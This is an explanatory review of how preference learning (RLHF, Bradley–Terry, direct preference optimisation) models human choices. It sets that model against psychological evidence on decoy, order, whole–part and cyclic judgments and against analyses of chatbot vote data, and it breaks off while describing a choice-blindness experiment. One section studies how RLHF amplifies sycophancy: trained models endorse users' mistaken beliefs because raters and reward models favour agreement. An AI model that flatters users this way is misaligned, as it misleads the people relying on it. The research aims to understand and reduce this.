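# Context-dependent and non-classical human judgment in preference learning

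## What does reward learning assume about human judgment?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's choices. Chatbot developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and treat the choices as measurements of value. Psychologists have found that such choices shift with the other options shown, the order of the questions, and sometimes the act of answering itself. The standard training method does not account for these shifts. Whether it should depends first on what the method assumes a human choice is, which is easiest to see by following a single choice.

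### From a vote to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

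*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preference data with a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to plead busyness and adds that professors have to deal with it. A rater picks the polite one, and the training data record the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces also ask raters how strongly they prefer the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

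The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training pushes the preferred response's number above the rejected one's, across all the votes. The last step trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Given the drift penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The score can therefore be calculated from how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The method puts this quantity into the same rule for human choice and trains on the votes directly, so it keeps the same assumptions about the people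 voting.

### The rule that links votes to scores

That picture is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

or, equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scores stand in for utility, a number that says how much a person values an option.

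Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a more general version, the Boltzmann-rational rule, in which a person chooses each option from a set with probability proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the option's reward. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their chance of choosing the best option approaches 1. Comparing two answers is the two-option case, but Jeon and colleagues also apply the rule to many other kinds of behavior. For example, they treat a person switching a robot off as a choice between "off" and doing nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the Bradley–Terry model is the same rule with β set to 1. The survey adds that votes alone cannot determine β, because doubling every reward and halving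 β leaves all the predictions unchanged.

The formula can fix the probability that people prefer one option to another even if nobody has compared the two. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Score differences add, so the odds multiply, which gives (7/3)² ≈ 5.44, or an 84.5% probability of choosing A over C.

This is the product rule for odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) state it another way in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*: in a round of three votes, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Cycles can still occur by chance, and in the example each direction has a probability of about 7.6%.

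Much of the rule's appeal is that it can fill in missing comparisons, since a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes a taste test of four versions of one product in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Ratings fitted to 372 comparisons of the other pairs imply that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. The model passed a test of fit on those data. Bradley reports that it usually fits well in food and consumer testing, and that when it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic the others lack, which may sway people whenever that product is in the comparison.

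### Where the rule came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He supposed that each item, such as a handwriting sample, evokes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. He assumed that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste and smell tests, where small sets of samples avoid tiring the palate. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model use slightly different curves, but Hamilton and colleagues say that the fitted models are usually very similar.

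In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on choices instead of an account of impressions. Under this condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If tea is twice as popular as coffee when a café sells only those two, it stays twice as popular when the café adds cocoa. Luce's choice axiom, which expresses this condition, yields the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs and the Boltzmann form for larger sets. Thurstone's account can also lead to the Bradley–Terry formula. In a random utility model, people choose the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary randomly between people or occasions. Zeng and colleagues show that such a model yields the formula if the random parts of the utilities are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve.

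Luce's condition cannot be tested on ordinary training data, in which raters compare two answers at a time. The condition relates choices from a set to choices from smaller sets inside it, and a pair contains no smaller set that still offers a choice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) therefore call the axiom vacuous for two-option data in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The product rule can still be tested on such data, but a developer cannot learn from these votes whether a third answer would have changed the odds between the two.

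### What the rule takes for granted

The formula packs several claims about people into one line, and they can fail separately.

Reward learning gives each answer one stable score that doesn't depend on who is judging or when. Bradley retells a case from his 1952 paper with Terry that fits this assumption poorly. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other in 7 of 10. Pooling the votes gives that diet a middling score that describes neither judge.

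Reward learning also assumes that the other options do not influence how a person judges each one. For larger sets, this is Luce's condition. For pairs, Thurstone assumed that the excellence a person perceives in one specimen does not affect the excellence they perceive in the other. He did not think this was strictly true, since a generous mood makes both specimens seem better and an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse. But he guessed that the contrast effect was slight for complicated things like handwriting, and he set the correlation to zero to keep the equations manageable. Whether his guess holds for two long chatbot answers is an empirical question.

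Reward learning also assumes that the chance of choosing A over B doesn't depend on which answer comes first or what the rater looked at before. Statisticians did not take this for granted. Bradley cites an analysis of paired comparisons by Henry Scheffé, also from 1952, that allows for order effects.

Reward learning also assumes that answering doesn't change the rater, so the two-hundredth vote of the day reflects the same preferences as the first. Lambert lists this among the weak points of reward modelling, since preferences may shift as people label many examples in a row, while the model treats the labels as independent.

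Finally, reward learning assumes that the noise is independent. A slip on one vote doesn't help predict slips on the next, and in the random utility version, a momentary liking for A doesn't help predict one for B. Some random utility models allow correlated noise, but even these keep regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the chance that people choose an existing one.

Reward learning also depends on a choice about what the score behind a preference measures. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied tasks in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption was that people add up the rewards earned within each clip. A car speeding towards a wall can then score higher than a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, because the first clip ends before the crash. Knox and colleagues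 assumed instead that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour, which would favour the escape in a grid-world driving-style task. They tested both rules on the same human votes, collected in a grid world, and theirs predicted preferences better and led to better-aligned behaviour.

Lambert calls the standard Boltzmann rule a useful approximation that often works well, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that it has practical and theoretical attractions, even though the paper argues for richer models of human choice. But an approximation that is good on average can still go wrong in a consistent direction, and it helps to name the ways that might happen.

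### Names for the departures

A context effect occurs when the other options or the setting change how a person judges an option. For example, a £40 bottle of wine looks extravagant on a list where the most expensive bottle is £45, but sensible on a list with prices up to £200.

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the questions or options. For example, lemonade tastes more sour after cake than before it.

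A judgment is non-additive when the probability or value a person assigns to a whole does not match the sum of what they assign to its parts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the famous example of Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is outspoken and worried about discrimination. Most people think it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

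A preference cycle is a pattern in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Imagine a flat-hunter who cares about rent, commute and space, and picks whichever flat wins on two of the three. Flat A can beat B on rent and space, B can beat C on rent and commute, and C can beat A on commute and space. No set of scores reproduces this, because the scores would have to go down at every step and end up where they began. (A preference function, which records a probability for each pair and no score for single answers, has no such trouble.)

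Answers are non-classical if no single joint probability distribution over pre-existing answers can reproduce them, even after allowing for the direct influence of one question on the next. Suppose you ask a friend about three restaurants, always two at a time, whether she would eat there tonight. In every pair, she says yes to one and no to the other. She can't be reading from a fixed list of answers, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, and switching between such lists doesn't help. Her answers still aren't non-classical, because she eats dinner only once, so a yes to one restaurant prompts a no to the next, and the definition allows for that influence.

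For the same reason, an order effect alone does not show that judgment is non-classical. Eating cake first changes how lemonade tastes, and classical probability can represent this with one distribution of ratings for lemonade on a clean palate and another for lemonade after cake.

### Why systematic error matters more than random error

Random errors in raters' judgments average out over many votes. If raters pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, the share observed in 100 votes will typically be within about five percentage points of 60%, and in 10,000 votes within about half a point. With enough votes, the better answer comes out ahead. But if the raters share a weakness for flattery that lowers the better answer's share to 45%, collecting more votes will only give a more precise estimate of that 45%.

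Horter and colleagues argue that a fixed rationality parameter, β, treats every departure from the scores as uniform noise. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a rule with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. But lowering β only moves the predicted choices closer to 50%. For any positive β, the rule still predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins most of the votes, so if a bias has reversed the majority's choice, lowering β weakens the error in what is learned without correcting it.

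Training can amplify raters' bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the effect. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's mistake in half its answers, and raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.2. In this simple case of the paper's formula, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(strength × gap), where strength is higher when developers penalise drift from the starting model less. At a strength of 1, the trained model endorses the mistake 55% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. At a strength of 10, it does so 88% of the time.

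The tilt depends on the average log-odds rather than the number of wins, so a few heavy losses for answers that endorse the mistake can outweigh many narrow wins. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models for this bias. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken hint, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The team then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so stronger optimisation amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward model favours. The experiment did not trace the reward models' bias to particular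 raters, but the analysis applies to any consistent bias in raters' votes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the same amplification argument beyond sycophancy.

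## How do context and order change human judgments?

For more than half a century, psychologists have tested whether people assign a fixed value to each option, and they have found many cases where people don't. Some of these findings recur in almost every setting studied, but others disappear when researchers describe an option with a photograph instead of a number.

### Other options in the set

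In the best-known case, adding an option that almost nobody wanted changed how people chose among the others. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and televisions. The students knew two facts about each option. For example, one beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third beer that cost $1.80 and was rated 40, which gave them no reason to choose it over the first. Students chose decoys about 2% of the time, but when one was added, the share choosing the option that beat it rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

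In the attraction effect, adding an option makes people more likely to choose one of the existing options. This violates regularity, so it is a problem even for random utility models.

The effect varied in size from the start, with an average gain of 16 points for televisions and 2 for lotteries. Decoys worked best when they extended the range of the attribute on which the favoured option was weak. The beer with a rating of 40 does this, making a rating of 50 look less bad. Huber and colleagues also had 93 students repeat the task two weeks later without the decoys. In this within-person comparison, the favoured option's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. They attributed this much smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

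Two related effects occur without a useless option. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) illustrates the compromise effect with cars. Car A costs $25,000 and does 35 miles to the gallon, and car B costs $20,000 and does 30. When a $30,000 car that does 40 is added, A becomes the middle option and its share of buyers rises relative to B's. In the similarity effect, the added car is nearly a copy of A and draws most of its buyers from A, so B's share rises relative to A's. Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the added car changes the odds of choosing A over B. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity, since B's share can rise relative to A's without anyone switching to B.

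For thirty years marketing scholars treated the attraction effect as large and dependable. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies and concluded that the effect occurs mostly when options are described only by numbers. They found a significant effect in four of five studies where every attribute was a bare number, and in two of five where a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers. They did not find it in any of 27 other studies, where people could see or experience at least one attribute. One of these showed a significant reversal, in which adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters cut the share of the rival spring water from 70% to 52%.

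Several of these studies were small (one had 68 people), so they could easily have missed a gain of nine points. The more convincing evidence comes from studies that kept the options constant and changed only their presentation. Frederick and colleagues offered 791 people a 73% chance of $12 or a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy that gave a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as percentages, adding the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the same chances appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

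An earlier team had found an attraction effect for products that came with both a quality rating and a verbal description of quality. Frederick and colleagues reproduced the result with those materials, but they found no effect when they removed the rating and kept the words. This bears directly on chatbot answers, which raters normally see as text without quality ratings.

Researchers still dispute where the boundary lies. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) puts it between quantitative and qualitative attributes, so pictures could produce the effect if they show an amount of something. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, suggest that it depends on how precisely people can determine an attribute's value. They also review evidence that page layout matters. When options appear as rows of a table, people show attraction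 and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When the same information is presented with the options as columns, the similarity effect appears in its usual direction, the compromise effect reverses and the attraction effect nearly disappears.

Context effects also depend on how long people take to choose. Spektor and colleagues report that deadlines weaken the attraction and compromise effects, while the similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second to answer. Across eight experiments without a deadline, very fast choices showed a reversed attraction effect and slower ones showed the standard effect. The attraction and compromise effects grow when people take longer, which counts against the idea that they are just carelessness.

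Some of the conflict between studies may also come from how they combine choices. Many recent experiments place the same two options in two sets of three, each built to favour a different one of the two, and then pool the choices. Katsimpokis and colleagues give the example of someone who picks the favoured option 30 times out of 50 in one set and 10 times out of 25 in the other. The two rates, 60% and 40%, average 50%, which means there is no context effect. Pooling gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. When they reanalysed data from five published articles using the simple average of the two rates, the evidence for context effects partly changed. They also cite work showing that a population can show a context effect even when no individual in it does, if it mixes groups of people with strong but different tastes.

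Recent results are also mixed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) wrote new descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans and showed them to 501 Americans. They found an attraction effect (p = .01) but no overall compromise effect (p = .38), although a follow-up analysis found one among the people who took longest to answer.

### Choosing, pricing and judging alone

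People can also reverse a preference when the options stay the same and only the form of the answer changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets, one safe and one a long shot. In a typical pair, from a later experiment, the safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each bet is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet over the long shot but ask a higher price for the long shot when selling each bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

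This result has replicated unusually well. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again in 1973 with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who played for their own money. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that it came from poor incentives or some other flaw in the psychologists' methods. They paid people according to their answers and tested for other possible flaws, but still found the reversal.

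Christopher Hsee found another kind of reversal in 1996. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with, whereas a torn cover looks bad even without a comparison. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) ran close replications of a later set of Hsee's studies on the same theme, with mostly successful results.

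In preference learning, raters usually judge two answers side by side, while a user normally reads only one. If some qualities are easy to judge only in a comparison, raters may give those qualities more weight than users would.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from this literature that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences. Not every famous case has replicated, though. Peng and colleagues tested 600 people for default effects, in which people tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. A default toward green energy had a large effect, but a default toward organ donation had no detectable effect, even though the team used the original study's wording.

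### Earlier questions

In September 1997 a Gallup poll asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
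| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved toward the other's when people rated the other man first. The gap between their ratings was 18 points when each was rated first and 3 points when each was rated second.

With several hundred people in each half, chance would seldom produce shifts of seven or eight points, but a single poll is not overwhelming evidence. An older pair of questions produced a larger effect, which was later replicated. In 1948, 36% of Americans said that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. Among people who were first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% said so. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, when attitudes had softened, and still found a difference, with 55% agreeing in the first group and 75% in the second. People who have claimed a right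 for their own side seem to feel obliged to grant it to the other.

Kang calls order effects of this kind pervasive. Wang and colleagues used 72 datasets, most from national surveys, to test the QQ equality, a prediction about how often the two answers agree in each order. The direction of the shift is much harder to predict than its existence, so a survey designer who knows that order matters still would not know which way to correct. In a 1995 Gallup poll on Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, for instance, the gap between the two ratings was wider when each man came second. Gingrich's rating fell from 41% when he came first to 33% when he came second, while Dole's rose from 60% to 64%.

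### Wholes and parts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman created the Linda problem. In one version, published in 1983, they showed 142 students only two statements, that Linda was a bank teller and that she was a feminist bank teller, and 85% said the second was more probable. One objection is that people who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might read it as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer would not be a mistake.

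A between-subjects design deals with that objection, because each person sees only one of the two statements. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 2,058 American adults. On average, people who judged the feminist bank teller gave higher probabilities than people who judged the bank teller, both the first time and when everyone answered again about three weeks later. No single person breaks a rule of probability, since each gives only one judgment, but the two groups' averages cannot both be right.

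The wording of the question still makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people about a health survey of men. When they asked for percentages, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack, which is an error because the second group includes the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error.

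The largest recent dataset comes from Huang and colleagues, who asked 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election for 78 probability judgments each about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) report in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* that people often rated a pair of wins as more likely than one of the two wins alone. Participants also committed the disjunction fallacy by rating "one or the other" as less likely than one of its parts. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite did not reliably add up to 100%, even though they made those judgments within the same block of questions. Imannezhad and colleagues find this last result the most surprising and note that nobody has yet established how robust it is across other tasks.

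People also tend to give a possibility a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked 120 students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Psychologists call such judgments subadditive, because the estimate for the whole is less than the sum of the estimates for its parts. Listing the parts within a single question raises estimates less reliably. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples left the estimate about the same, and that listing unusual ones lowered it.

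The disjunction effect is a pattern in decisions that violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle holds that if you would take an action whether or not some event happens, you should take it without knowing. Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they were offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii just after a hard exam. Of those who imagined that they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those who imagined that they had failed. Of those who imagined that they did not yet know the result, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to put off the decision until they knew.

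Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern with a repeated coin toss that paid $200 or cost $100. Most students would play again after a win (69%) and after a loss (59%), but only 36% would play again without knowing the result of the first toss. Ziano and colleagues (2021) ran close replications of both problems with 890 people. The holiday result held up well, but the gamble result did not. The gamble's weaker replication matters because researchers often use it to compare theories of judgment.

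### Preferences that run in a circle

Tversky's 1969 experiment on preference cycles used five gambles. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chances of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. People saw the chances as a shaded area on a wheel, where a difference of one twenty-fourth is hard to see, so they tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was plain and they chose the better chance, which made their preferences circular.

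Tversky chose his eight participants from a group of 18 because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to cyclic preferences. He then showed them each pair of options 20 times. Most of them produced cycles, but because he selected them this way, the study does not estimate how common cycles are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the interpretation in 2011, arguing that a cycle in someone's majority choices does not show that the person ever held circular preferences. Suppose a diner's mood gives her one of three equally likely rankings: soup, salad, pasta; salad, pasta, soup; or pasta, soup, salad. Her preferences are orderly at any moment, but over many visits she picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, each two times in three. Shifting moods of this kind can explain any cycle of three in which the three majority percentages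 total at most 200%. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests of this sort to Tversky's data, other published studies and a new experiment, and found that most individuals' choices were consistent with orderly preferences that vary.

Michael Birnbaum objected that the reanalysis treats a person's repeated answers as independent, when people may remember their earlier answers or slowly change their views. Even if the reanalysis is right, it supports human rationality more than it supports the Bradley–Terry model, because no fixed set of scores can reproduce the diner's choices, even if she ranks the options consistently at each meal.

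### Answering as a cause

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. For half a century psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes what people like.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the original method, which had people rate items, choose between them and rate them again. Suppose someone gives two toasters the same rating but slightly prefers the first. She will probably choose the first, and her second ratings will probably favour it too, because her first ratings missed that slight preference. Her ratings spread apart even though her preferences haven't changed. Later experiments allowed for this, for example by comparing people who chose before the second rating with people who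 chose after it. Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies that avoid the problem and found that choosing does change preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than the original method suggested. Kanwal and Tran add that the change happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gave people false feedback about their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions that came up later. Many justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details that only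 the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness, and others have since tried the same kind of switch on people who compare AI answers.

In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues let people choose from the same pairs of faces again. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if they had been led to think they had chosen it. This suggests that the switch can change preferences, which a failure to notice it does not show by itself.

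### Which effects can a reward model expect to meet?

The reversals between choosing and pricing have the strongest evidence, since they persisted when real money was at stake and when tested by researchers who were trying to discredit them. Question-order effects and the Linda effect are also well established in general, but their size depends heavily on wording, and the direction of an order effect depends on the topic. The difference between judging options together and judging them separately replicates well when one attribute is hard to judge alone. Choice-induced preference change is real but modest.

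The effects of other options in the set depend much more on the materials. This is a problem for theories of context-dependent choice, which most often try to explain these effects. Later evidence gives little reason to expect decoys to distort choices among passages of prose, though few of these experiments used anything as long as a chatbot's reply. The classic papers alone would lead a developer to expect distortion in almost any choice among three answers. The evidence for preference cycles within one person is weaker still, while cycles in pooled votes can arise simply because people disagree.

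A decoy's effect also depends on how close the options are in value. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* tested decoys in choices where one gamble was worth more than the other. Decoys led some people to take the worse gamble, but the effect shrank as the difference in value grew, and in the first experiment it was indistinguishable from zero at the two largest differences. A decoy is therefore more likely to change a choice between two answers of similar quality than to lead someone to pick a bad answer over a good one.

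## Do these effects appear in feedback on language models?

The classic experiments used beers, gambles, faces and politicians, so their results may not predict how people compare chatbot answers. Direct evidence comes mostly from large records of votes and labels, plus a few small experiments. AI models now make many of these comparisons in place of people, but some of their biases are much stronger than people's, so findings about AI judges do not carry over to human judges.

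### Votes between related models

The largest record comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. The site turns the votes into one Bradley–Terry score per model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024 to test whether the scores correctly predict votes between closely related models.

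Take two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B. Leaving out ties, the larger one won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them. Their results against the same other models imply that it should have won only 60.3%. In log-odds, the implied lead is 0.42 and the observed lead is 0.61, about 1.45 times as large. Bakshi and colleagues call such votes more decisive, meaning that they are more lopsided than the difference in scores predicts. They estimated how much more decisive votes are for each kind of relative, compared with votes between unrelated models:

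| Relation | Example | 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

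The economist Gérard Debreu anticipated this pattern in 1960 with an example about recorded music. Two recordings of the same piece differ only in a few details, so most listeners agree on which is better. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is a matter of taste, so listeners split more evenly. Random utility models can represent this as noise that the two similar options share. In the Arena data, similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which suggests that surface features contribute to the pattern.

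The result held in most of the checks. Arena shows new models to many visitors just after launch, often against their predecessors, so Bakshi and colleagues checked whether timing could have produced the pattern. The multipliers barely changed when they gave each model a separate score for every week, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Ties affected the result more. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models. Including ties as a separate outcome reduced the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21, while the one for sizes hardly changed.

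The 2025 figures come from a smaller release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers jointly differ from what Bradley–Terry predicts (p = .004). But when the team required at least 50 votes per pair, as in the main analysis, the interval for each kind of relative reached or nearly reached 1. The newer votes are consistent with the older ones but would not establish the effect by themselves.

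Correcting for these effects hardly changes the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so no two sibling models swap places and no model moves by more than three ranks. The largest change in score would move a 50% win rate to about 51%. The error is a little larger between related models. On held-out votes, the standard scores put their log-odds about 9% too close to zero, which typically shifts a win rate by about one percentage point. A lab that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one would do better to collect direct votes between the two.

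Testing Luce's condition requires a third answer, so Bakshi and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. They treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. If the similarity effect holds, a model's answer should do worse against an unrelated model's answer when the screen also shows an answer from a model closely related to the first. The effect was clear for one related pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where the log-odds of choosing the unrelated model's answer over one of the pair rose by 0.40 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.69) when the other was also shown. For related models that differed in size or generation, the estimates were close to zero.

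It is still unclear whether the effect appears in the case that matters most for reward learning, where both answers to a prompt come from the same model. Reward models often train on such pairs, which are more closely related than answers from any two models on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries and call their test inconclusive. Votes between two summaries from one model were 1.17 times as decisive as votes between a human's summary and a model's. But the ratio was only 1.02 in the part of the data that the original researchers had used for training, and votes became less decisive as summaries grew more alike, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

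### The cyclic part of the votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested Arena votes against Bradley–Terry without using any information about which models are related. The method relies on score differences cancelling around a loop. For example, if A leads B by 1 in log-odds and B leads C by 1, then A should lead C by 2. If A leads C by only 1.4, the best-fitting scores spread the mismatch of 0.6 evenly, missing each of the three observed leads by 0.2. These misses are the cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce. Xing measures its share of the observed leads' sum of squares, which is about 3% in this example.

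Preferences can have a cyclic part in this sense without forming a cycle. In the example, the sizes of the leads are inconsistent, but voters still prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, which is a consistent ranking.

Xing began with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Chance alone can produce a cyclic share above zero, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate the same number of votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulations, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .008).

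The evidence for a departure is therefore fairly good, but the departure is small. Using scores in place of vote shares loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for sampling noise. By comparison, the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. The evidence weakened to p = .06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, and it was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes.

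Xing suspects that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but says that the votes are not enough to confirm this. The cyclic part may also overlap with the sibling effect, since more decisive votes between related models would also change the sums around a loop. Bakshi and colleagues tried preference models that can represent any kind of cycle, and these predicted new Arena votes almost no better than plain scores did.

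### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the choice blindness experiment to human feedback on language models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. On half of the trials, workers then saw a second page with the answer they had chosen and had to explain their choice. On four of those trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their selection.

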